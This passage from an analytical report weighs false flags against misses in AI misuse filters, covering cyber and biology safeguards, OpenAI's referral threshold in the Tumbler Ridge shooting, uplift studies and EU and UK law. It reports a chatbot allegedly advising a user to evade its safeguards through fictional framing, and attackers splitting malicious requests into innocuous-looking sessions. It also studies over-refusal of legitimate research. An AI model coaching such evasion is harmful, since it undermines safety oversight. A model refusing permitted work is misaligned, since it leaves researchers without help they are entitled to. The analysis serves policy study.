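| Simulated attacks to test defences: GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences: GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as chains of exploits: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% |

OpenAI used the first four rows to check whether its safeguards get in the way of useful defence. With ordinary access, Astra failed to complete 97.6% of the test exploits. With Daybreak Blue it completed 92%, so nearly all of those failures came from the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The false-positive rate for this kind of work is therefore around 90% or more, whatever the average over all traffic. Many of these refusals follow OpenAI's policy for unvetted users, so the company may not count them as errors.

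The last row shows that removing a filter doesn't help if the model itself refuses. Sol completed hardly any more of the advanced requests with Daybreak Blue than without it. OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of them.

The risk is that an attacker gains access. Once the filters are loosened, much of the protection depends on OpenAI having approved the right people. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's framework for assessing dangerous models covers what a model can do, not "who gets the keys". OpenAI's threat model for Astra also lists the dangers that an approved user might go beyond the work they described or lose control of their account.

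To limit them, OpenAI verifies users' identities, restricts what they may use the models for and requires legal attestations. Since September it has also required hardware security keys for individual accounts, which makes the accounts harder to steal. It continues to monitor vetted users and still prohibits the highest-risk kinds of help. Vetted users face fewer blocks than ordinary users but more accountability afterwards. Knowing their identities strengthens that accountability, but accountability helps little if the harm is quick and severe.

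### What the safeguards cost users

Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately intended. They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to adjust them later to reduce these interruptions. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, it chose to release the model with too many false flags rather than wait for better filters.

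Astra also refuses more harmless requests in biology. In OpenAI's tests of the model without its filters, unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found changes in the same direction.

Whether this was a good trade depends on the base rate, as it did for SkillScreen. If one biology request in 10,000 is severe, a million requests include 100 severe ones. Astra would respond safely to about 5.5 more of those than Sol, but would also refuse about 11,000 more harmless requests, or about 2,000 for each unsafe answer it prevents. The real ratio is probably lower, because OpenAI's harmless test prompts involve advanced biology and are harder to judge than most questions.

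There is less independent evidence about how users experience the filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models, not only OpenAI's. Security researchers complained of persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users, which completed only 57.3% of advanced requests in OpenAI's tests.

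Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, is more positive about GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a comment published in OpenAI's announcement, he says that it took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of occasional effort, and that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI chose the comment, so it may not be typical. But it suggests that wrongful refusals can delay a specialist by much more than the few minutes it takes to rephrase a question.

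Trusted access also takes time to reach the people who need it. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue. Until then, defenders outside the group faced the ordinary safeguards. Individuals can apply for the cybersecurity programme, but the biology programme is for organisations. A biologist working alone may therefore have no similar way to avoid being wrongly flagged.

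## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account flagged, reviewed and not referred to police

OpenAI reviews accounts for planned violence as well as for hacking and biological weapons. In June 2025 the company banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself.

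OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from its vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). Software detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so the company banned her but did not refer her to the police.

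People suing OpenAI describe the review differently. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's government alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected such a recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province names chief executive Sam Altman among those leaders and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

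| Step | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the account | By June 2025 | OpenAI's statement |
| Staff review it | By June 2025 | OpenAI's statement |
| About a dozen staff debate telling the police | 2025 | Press report |
| Two reviewers recommend telling the police | 2025 | Alleged in lawsuits |
| Leaders overrule the recommendation | 2025 | Alleged in lawsuits |
| OpenAI bans the account without a referral | June 2025 | OpenAI's statement |
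| Van Rootselaar uses a second account | After the ban | OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI contacts the police | After the shooting | OpenAI and the police |

### The standard for referral

The software had already flagged the first account, so a lower threshold would have made no difference to it. The reviewers agreed with the flag, but OpenAI's standard for referral kept the case from the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, quotes the company's own wording of that standard as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

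OpenAI had used one flag to decide both whether to ban the account and whether to refer it to police, and had set a higher bar for referral. Amazon's million mistaken reports show why that is normally sensible. An innocent user who is banned loses a ChatGPT account, while one who is referred may have police at the door. That still leaves open whether OpenAI set the bar for referral in the right place.

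The word "imminent" in the standard probably ruled out a referral whatever the reviewers thought of her, because the attack was about eight months away. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack, and they say the two discussed preparations in messages that began in November 2025. If the plan took shape that autumn, OpenAI could have been right in June that nothing was imminent. Even a reviewer who knew that she would attack a school the following February might have concluded that the case fell short of the standard.

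The standard also seems to have required evidence of the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss these with ChatGPT. Someone can be far more dangerous than the average user without mentioning any of them, and a rule that requires all three will miss people who plan elsewhere.

Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. OpenAI's reviewers may have a similar problem, since very few of the users they review will go on to kill anyone. But if the plaintiffs are right, at least two reviewers recognised the danger in this case, and better training or a shorter queue would not have helped. Their judgement had no effect because the company applied a stricter rule or because its leaders disagreed.

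Adding stages makes such losses more likely. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Software flags an account, trained staff assess it in context, and a limited subset goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, after which OpenAI may notify the police. If each of those three steps passed on 80% of the future attackers who reached it, the police would hear about only 51% of them.

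### What the police could have added

A referral adds another stage of review, because the police can investigate before they act against anyone, and they often have information that the company lacks. Officers had been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had seized guns on one visit. Before the shooting, nobody had both this police history and the conversations available to OpenAI's reviewers.

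The guns later went back to their lawful owner. A relative has said this happened about a month before the shooting. If so, a referral in June 2025 would have reached the police while they still had the guns. Keeping them might not have prevented the shooting, since the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school. However, a court filing in November alleges that police had returned a gun used in the attack.

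The same history also gives reason to doubt that a referral would have worked. The police already knew she was seriously unwell and had lived in a house with guns, and they had not prevented the attack. A report of violent conversations, with no target or date, might have led to one more visit and no lasting change. A referral would have improved the odds, but nobody can now measure by how much.

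### The second account

Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account after OpenAI banned her. O'Leary says that OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but that the company found this account only after her name became public. An automated screen missed the second account, so better detection could have mattered there, though it was irrelevant to the first.

Banning a dangerous user without alerting the police can also make that person harder to watch. The company can no longer monitor the user, who has learned that certain conversations get an account closed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical.

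OpenAI disputes how the plaintiffs portray the conversations. In court papers unsealed on 7 December, it says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). After a run of safety responses in autumn 2025, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90%.

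These figures support OpenAI's claim that its model often behaved well, but they raise a question about its monitoring. The exchange in autumn 2025 came after the June ban, so it must have been on a later account. If even a few hundred of the 1,800 refusals were also on that account, a simple count of refusals per account would have made it stand out. Refusing a request does little about the person making it unless someone notices the pattern.

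### How OpenAI changed its standard

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for referring accounts to police before the shooting became a political issue. O'Leary says the company worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months" before her letter, and that under the new protocol it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. In April OpenAI's published test was still an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but the company no longer expected the user to have specified a target, means and timing.

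If the looser criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had already banned. A company that lowers a threshold usually applies it only to new cases. For rare and very serious harms, reviewing old decisions is also worthwhile, because the people involved may still be dangerous.

Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, as Osman (2026) reported in March in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. This amounts to an audit of the cases reviewers chose not to refer, which is far more practical than auditing everything the software let pass.

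Solomon had summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in February. The Logic quotes Justice Minister Sean Fraser as saying that if changes did not come very quickly, "the government's going to be making changes". OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its software's thresholds.

On 30 October OpenAI announced further restrictions, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also be more cautious with anyone whose recent chats show warning signs of violence. These measures may make attacks harder to plan, but they would not have changed how OpenAI handled an account that its staff had already reviewed. They also restrict people such as students and journalists,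 who have ordinary reasons to ask about past attacks.

### Two hundred referrals in three months

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the new criteria made. The total also doesn't show how many accounts the reviewers considered, or how many referrals led police to a weapon or a plan. OpenAI intends to start publishing regular reports in early 2027, and these would be most useful if they included the outcomes of referrals.

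OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the two hundred police referrals. An image of child abuse is itself evidence of a crime, but writing about violence is usually legal, and a conversation that worries a reviewer may be fiction or an expression of anger or despair.

The page also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in those six months. Police can only ask about people they already suspect, so the company has to contact police first about someone like Van Rootselaar.

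AI companies seem to have had no shared standard to follow. O'Leary offered in February to help the industry develop best practices for referrals. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold for reporting, according to Fortune (2026). A common rule would spare each company from deciding alone how much risk justifies a call to the police, though someone would still have to decide where to set the threshold.

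### Whether companies should refer more people

Eby, Solomon and the victims' families want companies to tell the police more often. The best argument for this is that a missed attacker can kill many people, while a mistaken referral usually does far less harm. OpenAI has partly accepted this argument. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

OpenAI's reasons for restraint are privacy and the harm that police visits can do. O'Leary says the company has to protect the vast majority of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly. According to Edelson, OpenAI told *The Globe and Mail* that referring people too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Most people who worry a reviewer will never attack anyone, and some will be teenagers in a crisis, so the concern is reasonable even if it sounds like a weak excuse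 after eight deaths. A visit from armed officers can frighten these teenagers badly, and the loss of privacy is permanent once police have read someone's private conversations.

Wrongful referrals could also cause some misses. If people believe that talking about violent thoughts will bring the police, some will stop talking to a chatbot that might have steered them towards help. Others will move to a service that monitors less, as Van Rootselaar said she would after repeated safety responses.

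Elkan's rule can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one mass shooting is as bad as 10,000 needless police visits, and warning the police prevents one shooting in ten. A referral is then justified if the user has more than about a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out a shooting. Most people would take "imminent and credible" to mean a much higher chance than that.

Whether Van Rootselaar's first account was above it depends on how many accounts like hers there are.

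| Share of similar accounts that belong to a future attacker | Referrals for each attack stopped | Justified at these costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | About break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | No |

At 800 referrals a year, stopping one attack would take a little over a year in the top row and 125 years in the bottom row. The calculation leaves out the assaults and suicides that referrals might also prevent, and counting those would justify a lower threshold. Research on how often written threats lead to violence would help only if it covered people who describe shootings to a chatbot for several days, since they may be quite different from people who send threats to schools.

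Companies and police could also make each mistake less harmful. An officer who receives a referral can search police records before deciding whether to visit. In Van Rootselaar's case, that search should have turned up the mental-health calls and the seized guns, while for most harmless users it would turn up nothing. If a needless referral usually led to a ten-minute records search instead of a police visit, a company could reasonably refer many more people, though they would still lose some privacy without knowing it. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada could make this easier if the police agree to search records first.

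### The lawsuits

By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California, from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province. Thirty were filed in early September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports Eby's claim that these suits resulted from OpenAI leaving mediation. British Columbia sued later that month, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

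Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's. California law requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. In its 18 November motion to dismiss the cases, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn the police. The company also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

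Even if Stacey wins this point, the duty may be too narrow for his case. It normally applies when a patient explicitly threatens a particular target, and OpenAI's current criteria already go further than that. The conversations will matter a good deal here. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, including of advice on weapons and explosives.

The court's decision will affect how other companies set their thresholds. If they can be sued for failing to refer but not for a needless police visit, they have a reason to refer almost anyone who worries them. They might also monitor users less closely, because the plaintiffs' case depends on OpenAI having flagged and reviewed the account. A company that had never monitored its users would have had no such warning. A legal duty to refer could therefore reward companies for not monitoring, unless it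 required them to monitor as well.

### Judging a threshold from one case

Everyone who now reads Van Rootselaar's conversations knows what she did, so the warning signs look clearer than they can have looked in June 2025. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has the same weakness, because she wrote it after the shooting. A fairer test would be to mix the account, as it stood in June, with several hundred others that reviewers banned for violent content, and have experts who had not heard of the case decide which to refer. If they chose hers and ten others, the old standard was badly wrong, but if they chose half the accounts, including hers, the decision was much harder than it looks now.

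The case shows that a correct flag and a human review are not enough when the standard for acting is too narrow. It can't tell us how far to broaden that standard, because we would also need to know how many accounts looked just as bad but led to no violence. Those accounts never reach a courtroom or a newspaper, but OpenAI has them and could count them.

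## What a miss and a false flag cost in AI misuse filtering

With filters for biological weapons and hacking, people disagree about how common real cases are, how much harm it does to let one extra answer through, and how much a scientist or security tester loses when a filter blocks them. So two people can both accept Elkan's rule and arrive at thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Four positions on where to set the filter

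Anthropic accepted more false flags to reduce misses when it blocked almost all biology on Claude Fable 5 at launch. It feared a catastrophe and thought Fable could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a test of commercial filters by researchers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, likewise says that in safety-critical uses, missing harmful content is "much riskier than flagging an occasional benign input".

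How much false flags matter depends largely on how often they happen. The CeSIA team gave false positives half the total weight in its scoring, and misses on plain and disguised requests together made up the other half. It also found that some filters flagged every question worded like a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, argues for fewer wrongful refusals, saying that "refusal-first" filters disrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in AI tools. The paper quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a partner in the project, on using the leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Meta gave a similar reason for requiring more confidence before it removed posts.

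One argument for precision is that even a low false-positive rate affects many people, and few of them will get the decision changed. YouTube uploaders appealed only about 3% of removals in spring 2020. Chatbot users probably have even less reason to complain about a refusal, because rephrasing the question or giving up is quicker.

SecureBio, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, wants different rules for different kinds of request. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 test prompts written by PhD-level experts and sorted by how a model should respond.

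| What the prompts cover | Prompts | General public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous information | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dual-use research, which could help or harm | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary | 144 | Answer | Answer |

Elkan's rule applies in each row, with different costs and probabilities. The same reasoning applies to actions. Amazon, for example, could have removed an image from its training data on much weaker evidence than it needed to report the image.

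OpenAI relies heavily on checking who the user is. It says in its system card for Astra that vetting institutions helps it support advanced science "without relying solely on broad restrictions that may unnecessarily impede legitimate research".

These positions overlap more than the debate between their holders suggests. Anthropic also vets users, and SecureBio's rule for dual-use research would be useless without some way to verify researchers. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about how to treat people who have a good reason to ask a risky question but haven't been vetted, which depends on how much harm a miss and a false flag each cause.

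### What an answer adds in biology

A miss does harm only if the answer helps someone do something they couldn't otherwise have done. Researchers call this extra ability uplift, and the best evidence on it in biology is a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little lab experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured what a novice gains when a filter misses.

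Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better on several intermediate measures, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a 26% reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

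Novices gained far more on work they could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards of the time.

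A lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing lab work, is one of the explanations for the gap. If it were the only one, a miss would do little harm however good the models became. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to participants' notebooks and found another cause. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the lab. Of the 60 in the AI group who requested materials, 27 ended up using the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 did.

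So the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%. Many of the others had failed at a step where a better model could have helped, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The harm from a miss is therefore probably greater now than the 2025 trial suggests, though only a repeat with newer models could show by how much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic lab skills.

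More uplift doesn't mean a proportional rise in attacks, because few people want to carry one out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They were judging the risk in a world with such models, not the effect of one leaked answer. Doubling the risk of an outbreak would still be an enormous harm, though the forecasters expected it from uplift well above the range in the 2025 results.

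### What attackers have already done with AI

The evidence of actual harm is much stronger in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it. In another case, a criminal broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

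These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, so they can't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic separately examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, which were only some of its bans. Neither the cases nor this count gives a base rate without the total number of requests or users. The cases also don't show how much of the damage the same attackers would have done without Claude.

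They also don't show that a lower threshold would have helped. One Iranian actor divided the work into requests that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions. A filter that blocked those requests one at a time would also have to block many web developers. Monitoring that connects the sessions would be a better use of effort.

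Attackers can also get around vetting. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If such a key belonged to a vetted security firm, the thief would get the looser filters too.

Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Their stronger filters may have helped, but Fable came out only in June 2026 and was unavailable for part of that month, so attackers had much less time to misuse it.

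The biology cases are more ambiguous. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced work that could aid a weapons programme. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the work also had possible legitimate uses. Misses in cybersecurity have caused real but usually limited damage, while a miss in biology has a small and uncertain chance of causing something far worse, so a single value of L would be wrong for at least one of them.

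### When a blocked user can go elsewhere

Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters. If Claude or ChatGPT refuses an attacker's request, the attacker may turn to one of these. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and it estimates that such models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones. It concludes that if permissive open models are highly capable, strong filters on closed models "offer little practical security".

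If attackers can get most of the same help from an open model, L, the cost of a miss, is lower. For example, if half the attackers a filter stops could do the same harm with an open model, L falls from 1000 to 500 and the one-stage threshold rises from about 1% to 2%. But honest users can switch too, and if that halves B, the cost of a wrongful block, the threshold returns to about 1%. Open models therefore make filtering matter less, but they don't clearly justify a higher threshold.

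The Russian group and the criminals used Claude even though they could have downloaded an open model, which suggests that open models are still a poor substitute for some work. In Anthropic's case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million phone SIM cards, but the finished platform ran on local models. Banning the account ended Claude's help with the design but had no effect on the platform.

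Blocking a question protects almost nobody if open models answer it well, but if only the newest model can answer it, blocking may protect people until open models catch up. If the four-month estimate is right, companies should keep updating what they block as well as choosing a threshold, and stop blocking some material once attackers can get it elsewhere.

### What a wrongful refusal costs

Two tests of over-refusal in biology give very different impressions. In one, SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models and found that almost all of them answered almost every harmless prompt. Many answered 100% of them, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. SecureBio calls over-refusal a minority problem for now.

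LatchBio tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published papers. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. These results probably differ from BioTIER's because BioTIER consists of questions, while LatchBio used whole research tasks full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The same model may therefore answer a student who asks how a virus enters a cell but refuse a virologist who wants an agent to analyse a dataset.

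LatchBio also wrote 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so a filter that refused tasks at random would have done better on this test. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations. Stricter models therefore refused more of the hidden threats, but their refusals of honest work rose at least as much. LatchBio had avoided obvious warning words in the hazardous tasks, so real attackers may be easier to catch.

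The filter around GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 4%. Newer models may do better. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of LatchBio's hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model tested scored above 50% on both.

For most users, a refusal is a nuisance: someone who can get the same answer from a weaker model loses a few minutes. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected complaints from Fable's first days. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes a joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", but also mentions sessions that stopped partway through a task.

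Professionals can lose much more. After loosening Fable's biology filter in August, Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A count of refusals doesn't include this loss, because research groups stop sending requests they know the filter will block.

In cybersecurity, a false flag can lead to the harm the filter is meant to prevent. OpenAI says defenders need to "find and fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers can exploit them". Anthropic's report describes criminals racing to attack systems before their owners install a published fix. If a filter stops a defender from testing a flaw for a week, the flaw may stay open for that week. B should then include part of L, and it is a mistake to treat a block as the safe choice. This is why the low completion rates for test exploits under Astra's ordinary access matter.

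The burden is also uneven. In LatchBio's test, the gap between refusals of routine and hazardous tasks widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3, so the people most affected were those working with more dangerous organisms, often to protect others from them. Much less is known about the effect of language. SecureBio plans to add non-English prompts to BioTIER, which can't yet show whether researchers asking in Hausa or Hindi get more refusals, or whether attackers succeed more often by switching languages.

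### One trade in full: SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio's results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, let us compare the two errors directly. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the BioTIER requests that a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 100 would be harmful, and Astra would refuse about 17 more of these than Sol. It would also refuse about 37,000 more of the 999,900 harmless ones. That is about 2,200 extra wrongful refusals for each extra harmful request refused, close to the 2,000 implied by OpenAI's own tests.

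The base rate is an assumption, and the result depends on it almost entirely.

| Assumed share of harmful requests | Extra harmful requests refused, per million | Extra harmless requests refused, per million | Wrongful refusals for each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,670 | 36,600 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 167 | 37,000 | 220 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 37,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 | 37,000 | 22,000 |

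With the values used throughout (L = 1000, B = 10), catching one harmful request offsets 100 wrongful refusals, so the change is worthwhile only if at least about one request in 450 is harmful. For biological weapons, L could be vastly larger.

If each wrongful refusal wastes ten minutes, 2,200 of them waste about 370 hours, roughly a thousandth of the 350,000 hours in forty years. Accepting those refusals to block one more harmful request is worthwhile if answering it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of shortening someone's life by forty years. For an attack that would kill a million people, a one in a billion chance would be enough.

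The case for recall seems to depend heavily on the assumption that a wrongful refusal wastes only ten minutes. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 100,000 delays by a day a medicine that would save 10,000 lives a year. Each such delay would lead to about 27 deaths, so the 2,200 refusals would lead to about 0.6 deaths on average. To justify those refusals, the chance of a million deaths would have to be about one in 1.7 million, some 600 times higher than under the ten-minute assumption. Nobody has measured either probability. The dispute is therefore largely about rare, very large losses on both sides, which a count of annoyed users does little to measure.

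It also shows that looser filters would help most for professional researchers, whom a company can vet. Nearly all the delays to medicines would come from refusing their questions. If vetting removed those delays, the remaining refusals would be much more like the ten-minute kind, and a strict filter for everyone else would be easier to defend.

The test is only a rough guide to the real trade-off. Astra and Sol differ in training as well as filter strictness, so a lower threshold isn't the only change between them. If SecureBio used all 144 of its harmless prompts, the fall from 99% to 95.3% represents only about five prompts. BioTIER also counts an answer as a refusal if it avoids the substance of the question.

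The harmless prompts also differ from ordinary traffic. Those that cautious models wrongly refused were usually near the boundary with dangerous knowledge. If only a fifth of real harmless requests are like that, and Astra treats the rest as Sol did, the ratio falls from 2,200 to about 440. If the test used the full set, 37% of the harmful prompts concern dual-use research that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to access. A refusal counted as a success in the test may therefore be a false flag when a verified researcher is asking.

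A better filter can avoid some of this trade-off. Over the three months in which SecureBio finished its study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts, after Google added refusals in its API, and still answered as many harmless ones. When a company can still find changes like that, it is hard to justify accepting thousands of wrongful refusals for each extra dangerous prompt caught, except as a stopgap.

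### What European and British law requires

The law has so far covered filters on social media more than filters on chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives people a right to complain when an online platform removes their content or suspends their account. Article 20 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt.

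Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Tests of chatbot filters mostly lack this kind of evidence. The law doesn't set a threshold or an acceptable error rate.

The right to complain probably doesn't help someone whose chatbot refuses a question, because Article 20 covers only online platforms. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. In a private conversation, the company's own model writes the answer and one person reads it. A feature that lets users publish conversations might qualify, but that wouldn't obviously extend the right to private ones. Even if a chatbot's web search counted as a search engine under the Act,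 Article 20 wouldn't cover it.

Under the British regulator Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content, in force since March 2025, some services must scan uploads for known images of child sexual abuse. Services that use inexact matching should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, considering the risk of harm, the share of flags that are wrong and how well their other checks catch false flags. People should also review an appropriate proportion of what the software detects. Ofcom therefore lets the threshold depend on the second stage, much as in the two-stage formula. Amazon's scan of its training data would have been hard to defend by that standard.

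The Online Safety Act behind this code, as passed in 2023, covers search services, pornography providers and services where users share content with each other. A private chatbot that does none of these things falls outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties mainly concern misses. The extension might also help a biologist contest a wrongful refusal, depending on which of the Act's complaint procedures it includes.
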